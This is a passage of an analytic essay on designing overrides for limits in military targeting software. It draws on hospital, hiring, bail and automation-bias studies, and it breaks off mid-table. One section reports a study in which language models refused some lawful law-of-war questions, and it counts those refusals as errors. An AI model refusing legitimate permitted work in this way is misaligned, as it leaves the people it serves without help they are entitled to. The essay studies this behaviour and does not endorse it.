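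Strict limits often exist to leave a margin for error. Suppose a command sets its casualty cutoff well below what the law would allow because its estimates tend to be too low. An operator who overrides the cutoff because the estimate shows that the strike is lawful is relying on the same number the cutoff was meant to guard against. If every operator reasoned this way, the cutoff would no longer protect against underestimates.

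A better ground for an exception is evidence that removes the reason for the margin, such as live video of an empty street when the worry was unseen passers-by. The US exception for old imagery worked this way because it depended on intelligence showing no sign of change in the area, however strong the desire to strike.

Whether a strict limit should be overridable also depends on how often it is wrong and what happens when it is. Armies have published little about this, but hospitals have studied it.

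### What a nearly absolute block cost in two hospitals

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of software that blocked the combination at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania.

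The trial began in August 2006 and covered 1,971 clinicians, most of them resident physicians. When a clinician in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, a window announced that the software could not process the order and that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The clinician could then stop one of the drugs or phone the pharmacy. There was also one exemption inside the software, for patients who needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, and clinicians used it for only seven alerts. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was the hospital's standard practice. (HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* describes the control group as seeing an easily dismissed pop-up, but the researchers' own account mentions only the phone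 call.)

The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group, and in 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases in which the software would have raised an alert. After adjustment, the block cut the odds of reordering by 88%, but the raw reorder rate fell by about half, from about 86% to 43%. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

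Requiring clinicians to respond to an alert seems to change their behaviour far less than a block does. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested an alert about warfarin and a class of painkillers that clinicians had to answer before they could continue. It did no better than a commercial alert that required no response. The odds ratio was 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16, so the data fit a modest effect in either direction. The two trials used different drugs and control groups, so their results aren't directly comparable.

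The block also delayed treatment for people who needed it. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient was not given it preventively when that was appropriate. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The hospital's review board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the block to the control group, because it was so sure that the block would work. According to Penn Medicine, the board ended the trial after six months because of these four patients, although none of them came to harm.

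The four patients were about one in 13 of the 52 whose orders triggered the block. Strom and Schinnar could not tell whether the benefit outweighed this drawback, because they had measured only whether clinicians obeyed the alert. Finding out how much bleeding it prevented would have required a further review of medical records.

#### What carries over to weapons

The delays happened even though the designers had planned for urgent cases, with two ways past the block and an on-screen message explaining how to call the pharmacy. Perhaps the call took too long, or perhaps clinicians read "completely prohibited" and gave up. Either way, people may not get an exception in time even when the policy allows one. A military that blocks strikes on listed buildings should measure how long its exceptions take and decide beforehand how much delay would make it suspend the block. The researchers in the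 hospital trial checked for delayed treatment every month.

The hospital's message also offered a shortcut, because clinicians could get the warfarin order through by dropping the antibiotic. Targeting software could create a similar temptation if it blocked one building and immediately offered the next on the list. An operator in a hurry might accept a worse target just to get past the screen.

The numbers do not transfer to weapons decisions. In a hospital, the same patient might bleed from a drug or go untreated without it, so the doctor has reason to weigh both risks. In the clinic case, the attacker gains from the strike while the people in the building bear the risk. Also, nobody tries to trigger a drug alert on purpose, but an enemy who learns that the software never permits a strike on a listed clinic has a reason to keep ammunition in one.

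Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. Blocking the prescription makes sense in that case because the harm is grave and there is almost never a good reason for an exception. Many military limits also guard against grave harm, but good reasons for an exception are more common.

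### When a language model refuses a lawful request

A refusal that a company has trained into a model works like a hard limit for the operator. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, tried to measure how often models refuse. They wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and put them to 21 language models. One question is about what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. Every question had a correct answer in the source text, so every refusal was a mistake.

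Refusals were rare. Six models refused between two and nine questions each, or 0.4% to 1.7%, and the rest refused none. These figures may overstate refusals, because any reply other than A, B or C counted as one, including replies that ignored the format. Refusals may be more common in real operations, because the researchers screened the questions for violence, and a request to plan a strike would contain more of it.

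Johns and colleagues think that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" set off filters against violence. That is plausible, but nine refusals at most per model are too few to establish a pattern. (Their text also spreads the refusals of one model, DeepSeek R1, over nine categories, although their table gives it only seven refusals.)

Wrong answers were a much bigger problem than refusals. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%, so even the best models missed about one question in 22, and a confident wrong answer about proportionality is harder to notice than a refusal. Most of the models were small or are now several generations old, and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from recommending a target. Still, the study gives buyers a reason to test for both wrong answers and refusals before relying on a model.

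The paper recommends a separate program that checks a model's output against doctrine and passes doubtful cases to a person. For someone designing overrides, this has a clear advantage over training the model to refuse, because a commander can read the program's rules, see which one applied and decide who may lift it.

### Battleshort, or bypassing a safety device in combat

Engineers have built overrides into military hardware since long before language models. One example is "battleshort", which keeps equipment running in combat when its safety devices would otherwise shut it down. The name comes from the practice of short-circuiting fuses before a battle so they could not blow.

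The Department of Defense's *General Guidelines for Electronic Equipment* (2007) define a battleshort as a switch that bypasses normal interlocks in mission-critical equipment during battle. They define an interlock as an automatic switch that cuts the power when someone opens a door or cover. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes a computer battleshort that keeps the machine on even if a part has failed or the cooling is inadequate. NATO's definition also covers any other safety feature that might interrupt the mission.

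Shutting down an overheating computer protects it in peacetime, but in battle the shutdown might lead to the loss of the ship. An operator who uses a battleshort to override the shutdown only needs to believe that losing the computer later is better than losing it now, and can still trust the temperature sensor.

Even so, the override has limits. The Department of Defense advises against bypassing interlocks that guard against catastrophic faults, and recommends a light and an audible alarm on equipment with a battleshort. For maintenance work it draws the line by voltage. If opening a cover exposes between 30 and 500 volts, technicians can have an interlock with a bypass. Above 500 volts they cannot. Closing the cover cancels the bypass automatically, so a forgetful technician does not leave the next one exposed. (The guidelines are advice and do not bind contractors.)

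Targeting software could copy the automatic reset, so that an override for one strike ends with that strike. It could also copy the use of severity to decide whether to allow a bypass at all.

Battleshort is a poor precedent for overriding a no-strike entry, though. A crew using it mostly risks its own ship and lives, whereas an operator who strikes a listed clinic endangers people outside the force, who have no say. It is a better precedent for letting a commander run a drone past its maintenance limit or wear out a radar. Even those overrides can endanger outsiders, because an overheated computer that starts to miscalculate puts anyone near the target at risk.

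### When holding fire also kills

The robot's stop button rests on the assumption that not firing is the safe outcome. Missile defence is the hardest test of that assumption. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson distinguishes preventing an accidental nuclear detonation or launch from being able to intervene once somebody has released a weapon, which she calls "the missile defense problem". Doing nothing is safe when the aim is to prevent a launch. She writes that the few false alarms of the past 50 years caused no loss, mostly because of very conservative engineering. But once a weapon has been released, doing nothing lets the warhead through.

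Take the crew of an air-defence battery who see an unidentified object on their radar. If it is a missile and they hold fire, the people beneath it may die. If it is an airliner and they fire, the passengers die. Let p be the probability that it is a missile, M the number of people the missile would kill and A the number aboard the aircraft. Leaving aside failed interceptions and falling debris, firing leads to fewer expected deaths when

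p × M > (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p > A / (A + M).

Suppose a radar contact could be either an aircraft carrying 200 people or a missile that would kill 20 soldiers at a remote base. To minimize expected deaths, the crew should be more than about 91% sure it is a missile before they fire. If the missile would instead kill 2,000 people in a city, the threshold drops to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and neither the law nor most people's ethics reduces to this calculation. But the same radar picture can be a reason to hold fire in one place and to shoot in another, so neither overrides toward firing nor overrides toward holding fire are safe in general.

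Restraint is still a sensible default in the clinic case, because waiting keeps the choice open. The ammunition will probably be there tomorrow, and in the meantime the operator can send a drone to look at the building. For the air-defence crew, waiting becomes an irreversible decision within minutes. The difference depends less on whether a weapon is defensive than on whether a delay leaves time to correct a mistake. If enemy soldiers are loading the ammunition onto trucks for an assault that night, the clinic case becomes more like missile defence.

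Overrides for such systems need a different design. Requiring two people to approve an override toward force may be too slow against an incoming missile, so commanders have to settle in advance, in the rules of engagement, when a crew may fire. The stop still has to work instantly to save the airliner, but it should apply to only one object on the radar. If the only stop button shuts down the whole battery, using it to spare the airliner leaves the city open to further attack.

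### A procedure for sorting limits

The steps below sort limits on the use of force into hard, soft and advisory. An advisory limit is the mildest form of soft limit. It warns the operator, who can carry on without giving a reason or asking anyone. A separate rule at the end covers stopping an attack.

1. Split the warning into its separate reasons. "Do not strike" may combine a legal duty, a database entry and a doubt about an old photograph, and these can belong in different classes.
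2. Ask whether the attack would be unlawful if the facts in the system were right. If so, make the limit hard. Operators should still be able to challenge the facts, but someone else has to check the challenge.
3. Ask whether the limit describes something that no order can change, such as coordinates too coarse for a damage estimate. Make it hard if a mistake would endanger people outside the force. If it would endanger only the force's own equipment, a soft limit on the battleshort pattern may do.
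4. Ask whether somebody on duty could learn something that the software does not know, early enough to matter. If that almost never happens and a mistake would be grave, make the limit hard and send exceptions to whoever issued it. Otherwise make it soft.
5. For each soft limit, compare a mistaken override with mistaken obedience. If the override could kill outsiders and waiting costs little, require a second person. If waiting could kill, agree the conditions for an exception in advance.
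6. If neither mistake could do serious harm, or the limit only ranks lawful options, make it advisory.
7. Let any one person on duty stop an attack on a single target immediately. Where holding fire can kill, train that person for the opposite mistake too.

For the clinic, the procedure splits one warning into several limits. The table assumes that the photograph is old and the coordinates are rough, which would be ordinary faults.

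| What the warning contains | Class | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Duty not to attack a clinic that still has legal protection | Hard | Call off the strike, or show that the facts are different |
| No-strike entry that lists the building as a clinic | Soft, with a second approval | Ask for a correction, or for an exception if the case is urgent |
| Photograph more than 90 days old | Soft, with the commander's approval | Get a new photograph, or evidence that the area has not changed |
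| Coordinates too coarse for a damage estimate | Hard | Get better coordinates |
| Note that nobody has checked the entry for years | Advisory | Carry on, but preferably have someone check it |

The operator's report that the staff and patients have left is relevant to the no-strike entry, but it does not give anyone permission to attack a working clinic. The second person should read the original report rather than a summary, and check when the source was watching and whether it was the right building. A drone could then show whether people are going in and out.

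The strike is on hold until the second person is satisfied that the clinic has closed. Even then, it still requires good evidence of the ammunition and usable coordinates.

If the trucks are already loading, waiting is riskier, and the commander might accept a quicker check of the entry. The legal duty is still a hard limit, because an imminent assault makes the strike more valuable but is not evidence about whether there are patients inside. Anyone watching the video who sees a stretcher at the door can stop the attack without a second signature.

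## Estimating whether operators' overrides improve decisions

Operators can override a soft limit, but they may not be good at judging when to. An override helps only if the operator has information the system lacks and can tell when it matters. An operator who overrode at random would correct a few of the system's mistakes and reject many more of its correct answers.

### The break-even rate of false overrides

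Suppose a system advises against 1,000 strikes, and 50 of these refusals are wrong. An operator overrides 80% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Operator overrides | Operator obeys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal is wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| The refusal is right | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The operator makes 40 good overrides and 95 bad ones, despite overriding four out of five wrong refusals and leaving nine out of ten correct ones alone. Correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many bad overrides.

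Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, h the share of wrong refusals that the operator overrides, and f the share of right refusals that the operator overrides. Let k be the cost of a bad override divided by the gain from a good one. Compared with never overriding, the operator's overrides help when

h × w > k × f × (1 − w), which is the same as f < (h × w) / (k × (1 − w)).

If a bad override loses as much as a good one gains, k is 1 and the break-even value of f is 4.2%. If a bad override loses five times as much, k is 5 and the break-even value is 0.84%. The operator in the example has an f of 10%, which is more than twice the first threshold and almost 12 times the second.

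By the same condition, when the stakes are equal, the operator's evidence must be more than 19 times as likely to appear when the refusal is wrong as when it is right. If a wrong override is five times as bad as a wrong refusal, the evidence must be more than 95 times as likely. In the clinic case, suppose the operator overrides whenever an informant reports that the staff and patients have left, and that informants report this for 80% of abandoned clinics. With equal stakes, the policy does harm if they also report it for more than 4.2% of working clinics. That could easily happen if informants often watch at night or mistake the building.

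A second piece of evidence helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose the operator can override only if a drone also finds the building empty, and the drone confirms 90% of the good overrides but only 10% of the bad ones. That leaves 36 good overrides and about 10 bad ones. Overriding now does more good than harm if good and bad overrides count equally, but still does somewhat more harm than good if a bad override counts five times as much. The drone check is not independent if its crew got the location from the same informant, because they may be looking at the wrong building too.

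Whether overriding helps also depends on the quality of the software. If 200 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, the same operator would make 160 good overrides and 80 bad ones. Better software therefore makes the same operator's overrides less useful. Habits learned on an unreliable version can do harm after an upgrade.

The effect of overrides also depends on their direction, and an operator with the same skill can do harm by overriding toward force but good by overriding toward restraint. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations to strike are wrong, and the operator stops 80% of the wrong strikes and 10% of the right ones. The operator then prevents 40 wrongful strikes and loses 95 good ones. If a wrongful strike is five times as bad as a lost good one, the overrides are worth making, because preventing 40 wrongful strikes outweighs losing up to 200 good ones.

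None of this says what h and f are for real people. The best field evidence comes from employers and courts.

### Hiring managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. The firms encouraged managers to use the scores but let them hire whomever they preferred.

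The test was informative, since workers whom managers hired with its help stayed about 25% longer, after allowing for other changes. This estimate relies on the firms having introduced the test at different times in different places. Tenure matters to these firms because workers spend their first few weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues then studied 445 managers who made about 91,000 hires with the scores available. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. A manager's exception rate was the number of exceptions divided by the largest number the manager could have made, and it averaged 22%. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or roughly ten percentage points, the people hired stayed for 6% to 7% less time. If managers had mostly overruled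 the test because they knew better, those with higher exception rates should have hired people who stayed longer.

The researchers tested several other explanations. One was that these managers happened to face weak green applicants. Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same place in a later month, so their tenure could be compared with that of the applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellow applicants stayed 12% longer than the reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. Another explanation was that the managers gave up tenure to get faster workers, but the researchers found no sign of this among the 62,427 workers with data on output per hour.

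The main weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like someone who ignored the test. The result held when the researchers kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation but does not rule them out. Nobody assigned managers to override more or less often, so managers who override often may differ from the others in other ways.

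Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgment may be more valuable in complex jobs. They add that the managers in their study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to find out that they had been wrong. Targeting is much harder than hiring for a call centre, but an operator who never learns who was in a targeted building also has little chance of discovering mistakes.

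### Bail judges, and the few who beat the algorithm

In a large city on the US East Coast, an algorithm helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial by scoring their risk of missing court or being arrested again. The judges' only legal objective is to release most people while keeping this misconduct low. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

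A judge can override the algorithm either because they have a different tolerance for risk or because they disagree about who is risky. A lenient judge releases more people, and some of them will miss court even if the judge ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does. To isolate disagreement about who is risky, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

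By this measure, the overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be below half. Even so, releasing everybody would have led to a lower rate of misconduct (14.7%) than the judges had, on average, among the people they chose to release (15.9%).

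The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Their success was probably not luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. The peer-reviewed version (Angelova et al., 2025) gives the same 90% and 10%.

These judges are hard to identify in advance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and in similar cases. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict who did better. The only statistically significant predictor was a career in law enforcement, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

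The difference seems to lie in how judges use information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not measurably change. An operator whose unit has just lost people to an ambush might similarly overreact when judging whether the next ambiguous building is a target.

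Both studies suggest that overrides make decisions worse on average. Hiring managers who overrode more often got worse results, but how often judges overrode was unrelated to how well they did it. A supervisor who treats a high override rate as proof of poor judgment could therefore restrain the few people whose overrides improve decisions.

### Why the outcomes are hard to compare

Overrides are hard to judge by their results because nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice. In bail decisions, for example, a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody can observe whether the judge was right to detain that person. Released defendants are not a fair sample for comparison, because judges picked them for looking safe.

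Angelova and colleagues calculated what they could have concluded without estimating how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They first assumed that none would have misbehaved, then that all would have. Under these two assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The researchers got a useful answer because the court assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, depending on who was on shift. Strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, so the results of judges who released almost everyone show roughly what would have happened if stricter judges had released the people they detained. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge releases everyone. The answer depends on that line being right, though it changed little when they drew the line in other ways.

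Targeting has the same gap, along with other problems. If the operator obeys the warning about the clinic, nobody may ever find out whether it held ammunition. If the operator strikes, the explosion can destroy the evidence, and the people who assess the damage often work for the force that caused it. Commanders presumably give difficult cases to their best operators, which makes those operators look worse than they are. Commanders also have several legitimate aims, unlike the bail judges, who had one.

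Override rates also reflect incentives. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences judges face for certain decisions, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, while misconduct changed little. A military operator who expects an inquiry after every override could defer for the same reason, whatever the quality of the evidence.

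### Experiments on target identification

Experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the researcher knows the right answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

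People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand the technology. But these rates include changes toward both right and wrong answers, so they measure how much people deferred to the AI rather than how often its advice misled them. The sample also had few real experts, since only 25 people answered both questions on an AI quiz correctly.

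The follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates good advice from bad. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. It examined the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the answer for themselves.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

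The study also measured algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Cadets did this in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the aversion figures are probably far too high. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. They say the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the expected number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or 519). So the analysis seems to count cadets as rejecting correct advice when they had the right answer, saw the AI agree and kept it. The figures for wrong advice do not have this problem, since anyone who switched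 to a wrong answer must have started with the right one.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public, and people who can work out the answer themselves need advice less. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But in the same model, knowing more about AI did not predict fewer mistakes, which counts against the theory that the academy's AI training made the difference. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that it did. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became common in between.

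The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source of the advice had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The public made almost no distinction between the two. People with military training may therefore make good use of accurate information about how thoroughly a system has been tested.

The task was still very different from real targeting, since no lives were at stake and the cadets took the survey for a little course credit. The design could test whether people accept bad advice, but not whether they overlook a danger that the system has missed, which is the other half of automation bias.

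In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation had to tell enemy combatants from civilians and decide whether to kill, with a robot giving its opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information, but participants still reversed their identifications in response. Anyone who is right more than half the time will, on average, lose accuracy by reversing answers at random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and making it look more human increased trust only modestly.

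These participants had useful knowledge and gave it up. An operator who does this will accept wrong recommendations that he or she had already spotted, which lowers h in the break-even calculation. This problem needs a different remedy from overriding too much. Having operators commit to a judgment before they see the system's may help, though in both experiments people answered first and some still abandoned their answers.

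An operator's own account is weak evidence of how much a machine influenced a decision, because few people would describe themselves as following anyone blindly. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned in writing whether a machine could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. People may also be warier of moral advice than of help with identifying a target.

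Reliable software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As a system improves, its operators may become less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. Warning fatigue or a fast pace of approvals could add to this effect.

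### The Patriot and Vincennes accidents

Three accidents involving air-defence systems are often used as lessons about trust in machines, and they do not all point in the same direction.

In 2003, during the Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn, who draw on the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry among other sources, attribute the accidents partly to a failure in the systems that track aircraft and distinguish friend from enemy. They write that an error in an automated decision aid began a cascade of human and machine failures, and that organisational practice, which favoured the automated settings, made it worse.

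In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode this identification with their own wrong judgment.

In the Patriot accidents, someone needed to override the system to stop the engagement, and nobody did so in time. These accidents support giving crews the time, training and authority to intervene. The Vincennes case supports requiring people to justify a decision to fire when it goes against the system's information. A force that learned only from the Patriot accidents might train its crews to distrust their displays, which would be a mistake in a situation like that of the Vincennes.

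The remedy for the Vincennes accident depends on whether the crew knowingly overrode the system. If they understood that it had identified an airliner and fired anyway, that was a bad override toward force, and a second approval might have prevented it. If they misread correct data on their screens, as the usual account has it, they did not knowingly override anything, and a second approver who heard the same wrong report would probably have agreed with them. In that case the remedy is a clearer display, or a second person who reads the data directly.

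The organisation's part in the Patriot accidents also suggests that automation bias is not only a flaw in individuals. If standing practice is to leave a system on its automatic settings, an operator who defers to it is doing the job as the organisation set it up. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about future systems, which could fail because procedures require people to trust them more than their accuracy justifies.

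The three accidents don't help much in estimating how often people should override. Investigators study the cases that end in disaster, not those in which a crew correctly ignored a false alarm or correctly believed an accurate screen. The three shootdowns show that crews sometimes believe a false alarm and sometimes disbelieve an accurate screen, but not which mistake is more common.

### Maven in Somalia

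The closest thing to public field data on AI-assisted targeting is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. It compared US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, the US military introduced Project Maven's image-recognition software there. It found no evidence that the software reduced harm to civilians.

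Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises figures that Airwars published with The Intercept.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

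Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven may have contributed to both increases, by helping the military find more targets and by making mistakes about them.

But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the earlier requirement that strikes there meet a standard of near certainty. The looser rules alone could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike. The counts are also minimums, and they cover alleged strikes, some of which the United States may not have carried out.

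The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused civilian deaths, and The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases. The finding still counts against the claim that the software made strikes more precise, because more precise strikes should have caused less harm per strike unless something else offset the improvement.

The study also cannot show whether operators' overrides helped, because it does not record which strikes the software contributed to, let alone when somebody accepted or rejected its output. Shabibi describes a 2019 case in Syria that shows why such details matter. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack without having to override any refusal or warning. Two men were killed and a third,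 Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but people drew the wrong conclusion about the men inside.

No public dataset of overrides in real targeting appears to exist, and none of these studies uses one. The number of strikes that Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified, according to Shabibi. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how often people overrode the system. They would also need the outcomes to judge whether the overrides were right.

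### How a force could test its own operators

A military could estimate h and f by running exercises in which the organisers know the truth about every building. The share of refusals that are wrong should be realistic. If half of the refusals in an exercise are wrong, operators will learn to override freely, and the results will not apply to a system whose refusals are wrong one time in 20.

The exercises would have to be long. Suppose operators catch 80% of the wrong refusals, as in the earlier example. To be 95% confident that their false override rate is below the break-even rate of 4.2%, a force would need to see them handle about 70 right refusals without a false override. For the stricter rate of 0.84%, it would need about 355. A single false override would raise both numbers.

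Staff could also run tests on real cases by picking refusals at random and sending a drone to check the facts, whether or not the operator obeyed the refusal. This would fill in some of the missing outcomes. Assigning cases to operators at random, as the bail court did with its judges, would make comparisons between operators fairer.

Few operators will see enough cases to estimate reliably whether their own overrides improve decisions. The bail study had about 610 cases per judge, and its estimates were still generally too imprecise to grade individual judges. A force would have to pool results across operators and set one policy for a whole group. That policy would guard against the typical operator's mistakes, but it would also restrict any operators who, like the best judges, make better decisions than the system.

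## Designing the steps an operator must take to override

If most operators override too often, and supervisors cannot tell in advance who does it well, the procedure has to catch the bad overrides and still let most of the good ones through before the target moves. The steps below are for overrides that move toward using force, since one person should be able to stop an attack by pressing one button.

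In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) treats the interface as the operator's means of monitoring, switching off or overriding a weapon. The interface gives operators real control only if they find it usable and have trained on it. The same is true of a decision-support system, whose operators may know the target only from the screen.

### The steps in order

The times in the table are rough allowances for a trained operator, not measurements.

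| Step | Mistake it prevents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Show which limit applies and why | Overriding the wrong limit | 10 seconds |
| Show the evidence and its age | Trusting an old record or photograph | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Ask for a reason | Overriding by reflex | 1 minute |
| Get a second approval | Acting on one person's mistake | 5 minutes |
| Notify a superior | Striking in ignorance of other plans | Seconds, if nobody waits for a reply |
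| Restrict the override to one case and period | Letting the exception spread | 10 seconds |
| Restore the limit | Leaving a forgotten exception in force | None, if automatic |

The total is about eight minutes, and most of it is the second approval.

If the screen shows only one general warning, an operator who thinks it is about the old photograph may also dismiss the clinic entry. The screen therefore needs to list each limit on its own line, with the name of whoever issued it, what would satisfy it, and a separate override.

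The screen should show the age of the observation, not of the last edit to its record. If a clerk fixed a spelling mistake last month in a record from 2016, the file looks new even though the information is ten years old. The screen should also show when two reports come from the same informant, so that the operator does not count them twice. However, Puscas warns that displays meant to explain an AI system's reasoning add complexity, which can weaken human control.

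Asking for a reason probably does little by itself. In the hospital trial of the painkiller alert, making clinicians respond before they could continue worked no better than an alert they could ignore. A reason is more useful for giving the next person something to check. A reviewer can compare "source saw the last patients leave by the north gate at 14:00 on Tuesday" with a map and a drone video, but cannot check "operational necessity". A drop-down menu is faster than typing, but people in a hurry will tend to pick the first item the software accepts.

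When operators notify a superior instead of asking for approval, they do not wait for an answer. The superior may know that another unit plans to search the target building that night, and can stop the strike if the message arrives in time. If the superior has already given the second approval, the message should go to somebody else. It should go only to people who could act on it, because people who receive messages they cannot act on will stop reading them.

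An override for a clinic should name the building, the planned attack and an expiry time. Otherwise it might also cover the pharmacy next door, or the same building after the patients have come back. The expiry time should depend on how quickly the facts could change. Two hours may be reasonable for an empty building in daylight, but a clinic that was empty at dusk could be full of displaced families by morning. If the period is short, though, the operator has to start again when the aircraft is late.

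The limit should return automatically when the attack ends or the period runs out, much as closing an equipment cover cancels a safety bypass. It should also return early if new evidence contradicts the stated reason. If drone footage shows an ambulance arriving, the approval no longer rests on the facts the second person checked. If the clinic really has closed, the operator should also submit a correction to the map.

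### What a second approver adds

In the earlier example, an operator faced 1,000 refusals and made 40 good overrides and 95 bad ones. Suppose a second person reviews all 135. An independent reviewer who approves 80% of the good overrides and 10% of the bad ones leaves 32 good and 9.5 bad. A reviewer who approves 90% of both kinds leaves 36 good and 85.5 bad.

| Reviewer | Good overrides left | Bad overrides left | Good minus bad |
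|---|---|---|---|
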